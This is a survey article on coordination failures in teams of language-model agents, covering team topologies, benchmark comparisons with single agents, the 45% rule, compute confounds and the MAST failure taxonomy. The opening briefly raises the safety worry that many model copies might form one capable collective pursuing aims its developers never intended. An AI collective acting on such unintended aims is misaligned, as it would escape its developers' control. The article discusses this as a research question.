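# Coordination Failures in Teams of Language-Model Agents, and Whether Many Unreliable Copies Can Work as One Capable Collective

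## Agents, copies and the idea of a capable collective

A multi-agent system is a team of two or more AI programs, called agents, that exchange messages or share files to do one task. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text, computer code and commands. A developer can run as many copies of a model as the available computers allow, so teams now range from two agents reviewing each other's code to groups of thousands. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published in October 2026, describes a large team that searched data from millions of brain cells for connections worth investigating in a laboratory. On many tasks, a team does worse than one agent with the same resources, though many researchers expect teams like this one to achieve what no member could alone.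 The reasons teams fall short matter to engineers and to AI safety, where one worry is that many unreliable copies might together form a single capable actor with aims its developers never intended.

### Agents, copies and contexts

An agent is a language model plus a *harness*, the term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses for the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the commands in the model's reply and returns the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing. If a user asks an agent why a web page loads slowly, for example, the model might write a command to open the page's code. The harness runs the command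 and adds the output to the text. The model then writes the next command, perhaps a timing test, and the cycle continues until it produces an answer. Reid and colleagues do not count a program that replies once and stops as an agent.

This growing text is the agent's *context*. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, expresses its growth as h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)), meaning that each step adds the latest action a and the observed result o to the end of the context h. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, and once the context passes that limit, the harness must cut something. Apart from what the model learned in training, the context is all the agent has to go on.

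A *copy* is one of several running instances of the same model. Copies have identical weights, the numbers learned in training, so they have the same knowledge, skills and gaps. But as Reid and colleagues put it, each running instance has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. Models also usually choose words with some randomness, so two copies that start from the same text may take different first steps, after which their contexts differ.

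### Handoffs, orchestrators and the four topologies

Two copies running side by side count as a team only when one can affect what the other does, through a message or a folder that both can read and edit. Passing work or information across such a link is a *handoff*. In the simple systems that Reid and colleagues found in customer service, one agent reads a query and hands the whole query to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. More complex teams have an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It may also be able to overrule a worker or decide when the team should stop. Commercial coding tools already use this pattern, with worker agents doing sub-tasks in parallel.

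The *topology* of a team is the map of who can send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues distinguish four.

In an independent team, the agents work without contact and send their results to one collecting point. For example, a householder might ask three builders to inspect the same damp wall separately, then put their reports in a folder. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the collector only joined the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote.

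In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the tasks and receives every result before it goes out. The other agents communicate only with the orchestrator, which can catch their errors but can also become a bottleneck.

A jury is a decentralized team. Every juror can address every other, nobody assigns the work, and discussion runs in rounds towards a verdict. The drawback is the number of communication links, which is 66 for twelve jurors but only eleven for a chef with eleven cooks.

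A hybrid team of agents has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. Building sites usually work the same way. The site manager sets the schedule, while the plumber and the electrician agree between themselves who works in the wall first.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the steering of what each agent does. A team can exchange many messages and still coordinate very little.

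### The idea of a capable collective

The best-known picture of AI copies at work comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, with enough hardware to run millions of instances at ten to a hundred times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each instance is already brilliant on its own, so working together adds scale and speed.

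*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. It argues that today's models have uneven skills, which different tools and harnesses make more uneven still. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one model that can do everything, so companies will deploy many of them. Common protocols then let agents find one another and route each piece of work to whichever agent handles it best. At some point the network as a whole can do what no single agent in it can, possibly without anyone noticing when this happens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to groups of generally capable agents, such as fully automated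 corporations, whose joint ability might be superhuman.

Others emphasize how well copies might communicate. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel expects the workers of an automated company to exchange their internal representations directly, without putting them into sentences. He writes that the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He gives the essay as a whole a 25% chance of being roughly right.

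In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that copies of one model need not share three limits on human organisations: people have finite attention, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after. The copies have the same weights, can pass on their complete working state, including unfinished derivations, and can pursue a common objective. The paper also describes current models as still fairly poor at coordinating, and treats when that will change, if it does, as an empirical question.

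### Three routes from weak members to a strong group

Redundancy is the simplest way in which a group might succeed where a member usually fails: many agents try the whole task, and one success is enough. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one makes no difference to the chances of another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

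1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 30, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^30, or about 0.04. In theory, then, 30 copies of an agent that fails nine times in ten have about a 0.96 chance of at least one success. This result is sensitive to p. At p = 0.01, thirty attempts give a chance of only about 0.26, and reaching 0.96 takes more than 300 attempts. At p = 0, the chance stays at zero however many copies are used.

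The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption for copies. If they all succeed or fail together, thirty attempts are no better than one. The formula also assumes that someone or something can recognise a right answer. With p = 0.1, thirty attempts yield on average three right answers and 27 wrong ones, and a user who picks one at random still has only a 10% chance of being right. Redundancy therefore needs a good *verifier*, an agent or program that checks work before the team accepts it. Even a verifier that passes every right answer and only one wrong answer in ten would pass, on average, three right answers and 2.7 wrong ones, leaving the user with roughly a 50% chance of picking a right one. Redundancy is most useful in fields such as software and formal mathematics, where a test suite or a proof checker can recognise right answers with little effort.

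In division of labour, each agent does only part of the task. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator sends one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a third to run code that finds the trend, and then writes the summary itself. No agent needs every skill, and no context has to hold every document. But the report is right only if every part is right, so the agents' chances of success multiply and each added part lowers the group's chance, whereas extra attempts in redundancy raise it.

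How much a team gains from dividing work also depends on how much its members differ, which puts copies at a disadvantage. In an example from Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The paper measures competence by the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, so each has a competence of 1.8 alone. A team of one coder and one writer averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5, while two copies of the coder still average 9 and 1 and stay at 1.8. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since this should reduce conflicts of aim within the group, but their patchwork depends on complementary skills. A team of copies can get some of that variety from different tools, instructions and documents, but not from the model itself.

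The remaining option is for agents to check each other's work. One agent writes a draft, another looks for mistakes, and the first fixes them. This can make a group of unreliable agents reliable on tasks where spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding one, such as sudoku. But the checker has to catch mistakes the first agent misses, which is again difficult for a copy of the same model.

All three routes need a baseline for judging the group. *Superminds Test* (2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent if it outperforms its best single member. This is an easy test for a team of copies, since thirty copies may pass it just by using thirty times the computing power. Kim and colleagues used a harder test, giving the single agent and the team the same total number of steps, so that the team could win only by using its steps better.

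### What a collective needs beyond many attempts

From here on, *collective* means a group of agents that depend on each other's work, unlike agents making thirty separate attempts. This dependence adds requirements that the at-least-one-success formula leaves out.

The financial report shows how coordination can fail. Suppose the extracting agent passes on "revenue 4.2" without saying that this filing reports in billions, while last year's reported in millions. It read the figure correctly and the next agent calculates correctly, but the trend is wrong because the handoff left out the unit. Or suppose the searching and extracting agents each assume the other will look for later corrections to the filing. Neither does, because the team never agreed on roles. Or suppose the user writes halfway through to say they care only about the European business, and the message reaches just the orchestrator.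 Three agents keep doing good work on the old question because the team has no shared picture of the task.

A single agent largely avoids these troubles because everything it has done sits in one record. Kim and colleagues regard the loss of that record as unavoidable in a team, because what the group knows has to fit into messages, and messages leave things out. Imas and colleagues would reply that copies can send the whole record. That works when agents take turns. Reid and colleagues observe that simple customer-service systems, which pass on the original query in full, leave little room for misunderstanding. Sending the whole record works less well when many agents are busy at once. If ten agents each fill half a context with notes, the notes come to five full contexts, more than any one of them can read. Copies start with the same background, but they still have to tell each other what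 they have done.

Imas and colleagues give this a mathematical form, in a model of a firm whose workers may be people or AI copies. Output per worker depends on competence, on the gains from dividing work, and on a coordination score y that governs how well members build on each other's output. When y is below 1, output per worker peaks at a team size of

m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

and falls beyond it. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6, and a score of 0.9 gives between 16 and 17. At scores above 1 there is no peak, and a larger team always produces more per member. Competence does not appear in the formula at all. Making every worker cleverer raises the output of a team of any size without making larger teams worthwhile. The paper concedes that the equation behind this example is somewhat ad hoc, and the number 1.75 is an assumption, so it would be a mistake to read the sizes as forecasts.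 The useful part is the separation: better members and better teamwork are different quantities, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) draws the same distinction. A stronger model can compute more from the information that reaches it, whereas rules and protocols change which information reaches it. If that information is wrong, or if three apparently independent reports share one source, a better reasoner may just reach the wrong conclusion more fluently. Teamwork may also be hard to train. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's observation that agents trained together easily settle into working separately, without dividing the labour.

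Each route can therefore fail in its own ways. Redundancy fails when copies make correlated errors, so that later attempts repeat earlier mistakes, or when no verifier can tell the rare success from the many failures. Division of labour can fail in more ways: agents may be confused about roles and authority, lose information in a handoff, act on different versions of the task, or accept an early mistake and build on it. Mutual checking fails when the checker misses the same errors as the author, gives way to a confident wrong answer, or finds the fault but nobody on the team has the authority to send the work back.

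## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

Researchers can test whether these weaknesses outweigh the benefits of teamwork by giving a team and a single agent the same tasks. Kim and colleagues, who also defined the four topologies, ran the largest controlled comparison of this kind. In December 2025 they reported on 180 configurations and four benchmarks. They later extended the work to 260 configurations and six benchmarks, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

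### Six benchmarks, five architectures

Kim and colleagues compared five architectures: a single agent and the four topologies. They tested each on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A configuration is one model working in one architecture on one benchmark. Most teams had three workers, and the centralized version added an orchestrator. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept prompts and tools the same so that only the organisation of the work changed.

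The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (email, calendar and other office jobs) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
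| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The study's headline figures are relative changes. The +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on the finance questions, and the −70.0% is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0% in Minecraft. Across all benchmarks and team designs the average change was −0.3%, so a developer who knew nothing about the task would have had no reason to expect a gain or a loss.

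The traces help explain the two extremes. In one Minecraft task, the goal is to craft a diorite wall. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team split the same job between three workers. One researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting. The orchestrator had created two unnecessary jobs, and the messages about them used up budget that the agents could have spent on reasoning.

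On the finance task, the centralized team did better than a single agent. The single agent searched the web for news of a merger and found only surface results, then looked into company filings in little depth and spent its next five turns moving from one source to another. In the centralized team, one worker covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. No worker had to wait for another to finish, whereas in Minecraft each move changes the starting point for the next, so a second agent has little to do in the meantime.

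The difference between the finance and Minecraft results depended on whether the work could be split into parts that agents could do side by side. Difficulty alone does not explain it. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and finance scored 0.407 and Minecraft 0.419. These scores are weak evidence because they partly reflect how badly teams did on each benchmark, but the traces support the same conclusion.

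### Coordination overhead

Kim and colleagues measure the cost of running a team by counting turns. If T is the average number of turns per task, the coordination overhead is

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Single agents took 7.2 turns on average. Independent teams took 11.4, an overhead of 58%. The overhead was 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrid ones, which needed 44.3 turns. Despite the extra turns, hybrid teams solved 45.2% of tasks overall, compared with 46.3% for centralized teams and 46.6% for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents working from different versions of the task, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

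Messages are worthwhile when they carry useful information. Kim and colleagues estimated how much the exchange between agents reduced uncertainty about the answer. This reduction correlated with the team's advantage on the finance questions (0.71), but only weakly in Minecraft (0.18).

Overhead also grows faster than team size. A curve fitted to the study's averages gives the number of turns as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, or about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team passes three or four members. That seems too firm, because the curve was fitted to very few team sizes, and in their runs with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

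### The 45% rule

A developer would like to know in advance whether a team is worth building. Kim and colleagues looked for a rule by fitting a regression, a formula that estimates a configuration's success rate from nine quantities, among them the model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score on the same benchmark. The number of agents appears in three terms of the formula. Kim and colleagues derive the threshold from two of them, leaving out a small bonus for overlapping work in larger teams. One of the two adds 0.040 per unit of team size (on a logarithmic scale). The other subtracts 0.236 for the same unit, multiplied by the single agent's score. The two cancel where the single agent's score is

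P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

The threshold is on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average score, and converts to a success rate of about 45%. The rule predicts that extra agents will help below that rate and do harm above it. The intuition is that an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks can gain on only the remaining 20%, while a team has overhead on all of them.

For 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark tested, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. It was wrong for GPT-5 on software repair, where the single agent scored 65% and a decentralized team scored 70%. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Because they are expensive to run, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each. One task therefore changes a score by five percentage points, and the margin of error on a typical score is about 20 points either way.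 In five of the 15 correct predictions, the best team and the single agent were one task apart. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also makes it more likely that a team will come out ahead by chance.

A subtler problem is that chance alone can link low single-agent scores to team gains, even if teams add nothing. If a single agent has an unlucky run on its 20 tasks, its score drops and the team appears to gain, while a lucky run has the opposite effect. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this problem in their own test of the rule by measuring each model's ability on tasks other than the ones they were comparing.

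The regression gives the rule less support than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call saturation, the shrinking benefit of teams as single agents improve, their most robust finding, and cite p-values of 0.004 and 0.018 under two statistical corrections. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and 0.05 is the customary cut-off.) Those values belong to a different term, which reflects only that configurations tend to score higher where the single agent scores higher. The term that produces the 45% threshold has p-values of 0.105 and 0.084 under the same corrections, both above the cut-off. The threshold also depends on the 0.040 in the calculation, which is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155.

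The formula explains about 37% of the variation in success across configurations left out of the fitting (R-squared 0.373). The figure was 0.513 in the first version, which used four benchmarks. A much simpler formula that includes only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula is better at ranking architectures, and picks the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. But for three newer models on the browsing benchmark, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it chose a hybrid team every time, and the hybrid team was never the best.

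The idea that strong agents have less to gain from a team remains plausible, but the number 45 is better treated as a rough guide because it comes from one set of experiments.

### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most widely quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

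Kim and colleagues in fact use two measures. The one at task level compares failure rates:

A_task = E_team / E_single

where E is the share of tasks that the system fails. They put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for centralized teams. So independent teams failed about a fifth more often than single agents, and centralized teams about equally often.

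The well-known figure of 17.2 is the trace-level factor for independent teams, whose members never exchange messages. This factor estimates, from token counts in the traces, how much extra computation coordination failures cause. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) It is 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid ones. The factor does not count wrong answers, and it is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra computation, because independent teams have the highest value although the same paper records a coordination-failure rate of zero for them.

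The regression also gives no evidence that the trace-level factor has an effect (coefficient 0.014, p = 0.658). One reason may be that each architecture has a single value, applied to all of its runs on all benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate error amplification from everything else that makes a hybrid team different from an independent one. Kim and colleagues think that overhead and efficiency explain the differences better. One interaction term was statistically significant (p = 0.022), and it suggests that error-prone architectures lose more on tasks where a single agent is already strong.

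The errors that the researchers classified are stronger evidence for having the work checked. Independent teams lost track of facts they needed at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams, in which the orchestrator saw every result before it went out. The rates for contradictions in an agent's reasoning were 16.8% and 9.1%, respectively.

### Teamwork or spending

In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind Claude Research, one of the first commercial products built on a team of agents. The team is centralized, with an orchestrator that starts several subagents to search in parallel. *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies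 in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one after another and never found the answer.

According to the same account, teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in scores. According to passages that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Later guidance from the company, as Coleman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, put the figure at three to ten times for equivalent tasks. Teams use the extra tokens to give several agents the same background, send messages between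 them and write summaries for handoffs.

When a team uses four times as much compute as a single agent and does better, the gain may come from the extra compute, the teamwork or both. To remove this compute confound, a researcher has to let the single agent use as much compute as the team. Anthropic fairly replies that a single agent may be unable to use that much, since its context held at most 200,000 tokens and each subagent brought a fresh one. But that supports using separate contexts, which a developer can do without teamwork by running one agent several times.

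A team may also beat a single agent because it has more information. Ao and colleagues argue that more tool calls and longer transcripts can give a team this advantage, however it is organised. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up this argument. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran five team designs on 100 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search. They let the number of tokens vary because they considered token use part of a design. A pipeline of three agents working in sequence used about 3.6 times as many tokens as three agents answering separately. No difference in accuracy between any two designs was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

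Kim and colleagues matched token use carefully, but other figures in their paper suggest that the match was loose. They report the same average, 4,800 reasoning tokens per run, for every architecture. Yet a single agent could take at most ten steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 45 between them. Centralized teams also solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents but about a third as many per token, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. The match may have covered the text agents wrote while reasoning but not the text they had to reread. Whatever the cause, the imbalance favoured the teams, so it can't explain their losses in Minecraft. It may explain some of their gain in finance, though 28 points is a lot to explain that way.

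The simplest fair baseline for a team is a single model that answers the same question several times, with no communication, and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed the tables of nine published studies to compare teams with baselines of this kind. Five of the studies had tested the same teams against both a single answer from one model and repeated answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared against repeated answers. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not outperform the baseline in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so they are not a representative sample of the literature, but they show that the result often depends on the baseline.

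### Comparisons on newer models

Several experiments from 2026 fixed the amount of compute in advance, and teams showed no clear advantage in the first few. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a team that included a planner and an executor with a single agent, after an automatic search had tuned both. When both made the same total number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much compute, the two tied at 0.739. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) likewise found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when thinking budgets were equal.

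Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service, a setting that Kim and colleagues had not covered. They preregistered their plan and ran about 7,950 conversations in which a language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The single agent did everything itself. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, one agent handled the database and another advised on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the number of tokens the team could write, basing the cap on how many the single agent wrote. They did not match the number of tokens read, because in their pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and a team that repeats the conversation to several agents would have used up its limit on rereading.

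The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of model and company, and tied in the other. In the 12 pairings of the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In two pairings, the single agent was weak enough that the rule predicted a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no cap on spending, the team at best matched the single agent, and when it did, it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

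Part of this failure was specific to the team tested. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders it received to change records exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised to fix the problem and rerun the experiment if this happened. They built the fix but did not rerun the full experiment. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. In the pairing closest to 45%, switching that model turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team. Results varied too much across companies and models to show whether teams help less as models improve. The experiment does show that a rule derived from agents working alone on a task may fail when a customer is part of the conversation.

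Teams have also outperformed single agents in some comparisons. When Kim and colleagues tried newer models on the browsing benchmark, the best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2, which already scored 45% alone, gained only three points. This fits the idea that stronger agents gain less from teams, although all three models have the same score on the study's general index of ability. Anthropic's team of agents also did well at searching the web, where there are many places to look and no need to look in order.

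More surprisingly, teams can also beat a single model on exam questions that all the agents can see. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested two kinds of team across a range of compute budgets on *MMLU-Pro*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. In a mixture of agents, one layer of models passes its answers to the next, which combines them. Both gave better accuracy for the compute than repeated answers from a single model. The scaled-up methods gained between 4.4 and 7.1 points over a single pass, which scored 64.3%.

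Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test on the same benchmark with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got a different result. Debate between five copies scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over sixteen separate answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores could be chance, but the test rules out a debate advantage of more than about 3.5 points on this model. A mixture of agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting. Both results may be right, since a larger model could make better use of what its copies write.

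Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a mathematical reason to expect little from teamwork when every agent starts with the same text. The agents then build their messages from information the recipient already has, so the messages cannot add evidence about the answer. They can still help a model think, but so can letting it use more tokens on its own. For messages to add evidence, at least one agent must have information that the others lack, such as a filing that only one of the finance workers has read, and the team must then communicate it.

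## How multi-agent failures are classified

Scores show whether a team beat a single agent, but not what went wrong inside a team that lost. That requires reading the traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. The best-known study of this kind is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* lists 14 ways teams go wrong, which it calls the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The first version came out in March 2025 and the final one in October. The figures below come from the final version unless stated otherwise.

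### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

Six experts read 150 traces, each typically thousands of lines long. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with fixed ones. The experts wrote a short note on each failure, compared notes, and merged those that described the same kind of failure. They stopped when they found no new kinds in further traces.

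Such a list is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. Three of the experts therefore labelled the same five traces separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two readers agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first round gave only 0.24. After the experts rewrote the definitions, two more rounds on new traces gave 0.92 and 0.84. Cemri and colleagues report the average of these two, 0.88. That is high, but it comes from about ten traces and from readers who had written the definitions together.

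Reading by hand is too slow for a large collection, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and had it label the traces. It agreed with the experts on 94% of yes-or-no judgements. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two readers would agree about 74% of the time by chance, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.77. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels. The group used o1 to build a collection of 1,642 labelled traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents.

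### The 14 modes and their shares

Cemri and colleagues sort the failure modes into three categories. System design issues (44.2% of the labels) come from how a developer set up the team, including its roles, instructions, memory and stopping rules. Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) arises while the agents work. "Misalignment" here does not refer to aims that developers did not intend. Task verification (23.5%) covers failures to check the result.

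| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned job, perhaps into another agent's | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes work that is already finished | 15.7% |
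| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when its information is unclear or incomplete | 6.8% |
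| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent has a fact that another one needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives advice or data and does not use it | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% |
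| Task verification | Premature termination | The work stops before the team has met its goal | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place and passes something wrong | 9.1% |

Each share is a percentage of all labels. A run can have several labels, and some successful runs have them too, so the 15.7% share for step repetition does not mean that 15.7% of runs failed because an agent repeated itself. The shares for the rarest modes are the least certain, because about one in six of the annotator's labels is wrong.

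In one worked example, a team fails even though both agents behave sensibly most of the time. A supervisor agent needs contact details from a phone app and tells a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway and gets an error. It reports the failed login to the supervisor without mentioning the rule, which would have solved the problem. The supervisor doesn't ask what the app expects, and after several more attempts it marks the task as failed. Cemri and colleagues label this "information withholding", and the supervisor's behavior also fits "failure to ask for clarification".

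A chess program from ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, illustrates the verification failures. The user asked for a two-player game that accepts standard chess notation such as "Qd4", but the team delivered one that takes pairs of coordinates. An agent had reviewed the code, but it made only superficial checks, such as whether the code would compile, and didn't check the notation or the rules of chess.

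### Changing the team while keeping the model

If a team fails because of its design, a better design should help even when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer and reviewer. The original team solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks.

The researchers tested two repairs to ChatDev on a set of 32 tasks, where the unmodified system scored 25% (8 tasks). Rewriting the role instructions so that the agent with the proper authority had the final say raised the score to 34.4% (11 tasks). Changing the workflow so that work could go back for revision, and adding a check of the program against the user's high-level goal, raised it to 40.6% (13 tasks). The gains are usually quoted as +9.4% and +15.6%, but these are percentage points, and chance could easily produce differences of that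 size in a set of 32. The earlier version of the paper reports 33.3% for the unmodified ChatDev on this benchmark, so the baseline differs between versions by almost as much as the first repair raised the score.

A larger test used 200 mathematical word problems, which a student agent and an assistant agent solved together on the AG2 framework. Clearer instructions that included a section on verification raised the score by about five points, from roughly 85%. Splitting the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gained less than one point with GPT-4. The improved ChatDev still failed on most of its tasks. Cemri and colleagues therefore present these changes as evidence that design matters, not as a complete solution.

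### How far to trust the labels

MAST labels describe symptoms. The label "step repetition", for example, applies whether an agent forgot the first result, received an unclear message from a tool, or was never told the job was finished, though each cause needs a different repair.

The categories also separate teamwork from individual weakness less cleanly than their names suggest. Only two of the 14 modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent, and together they account for 2.75% of the labels. The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur in an agent working alone. The 32.3% is therefore not the share of failures due to poor communication. Coordination problems may still be common, because labels from other categories can also describe their effects. In the login example, an annotator could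 also have labelled the repeated attempts as step repetition, although the cause was a message that the phone agent never sent.

The shares also depend on which traces the researchers collected. The earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 tasks, put the categories at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. When both teams used GPT-4o, ChatDev had more design and misalignment failures than MetaGPT, which also simulates a software company, while MetaGPT had more verification failures. A different mix of frameworks would therefore have produced different shares. Most of the traces come from GPT-4-generation models and small open models, so the shares describe teams that few developers would build today.

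The list of failure types has held up better than the percentages. When the Berkeley group applied it to two frameworks and two benchmarks that had not been used to develop it, human readers agreed well (κ = 0.79). Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared 27 papers on agent failures and found that MAST's categories closely match their own groupings. The match is weaker support because they built those groupings from a pool of published failure types that included MAST's 14. They also point out that coordination and communication were central problems in research on multi-agent systems decades before language models.

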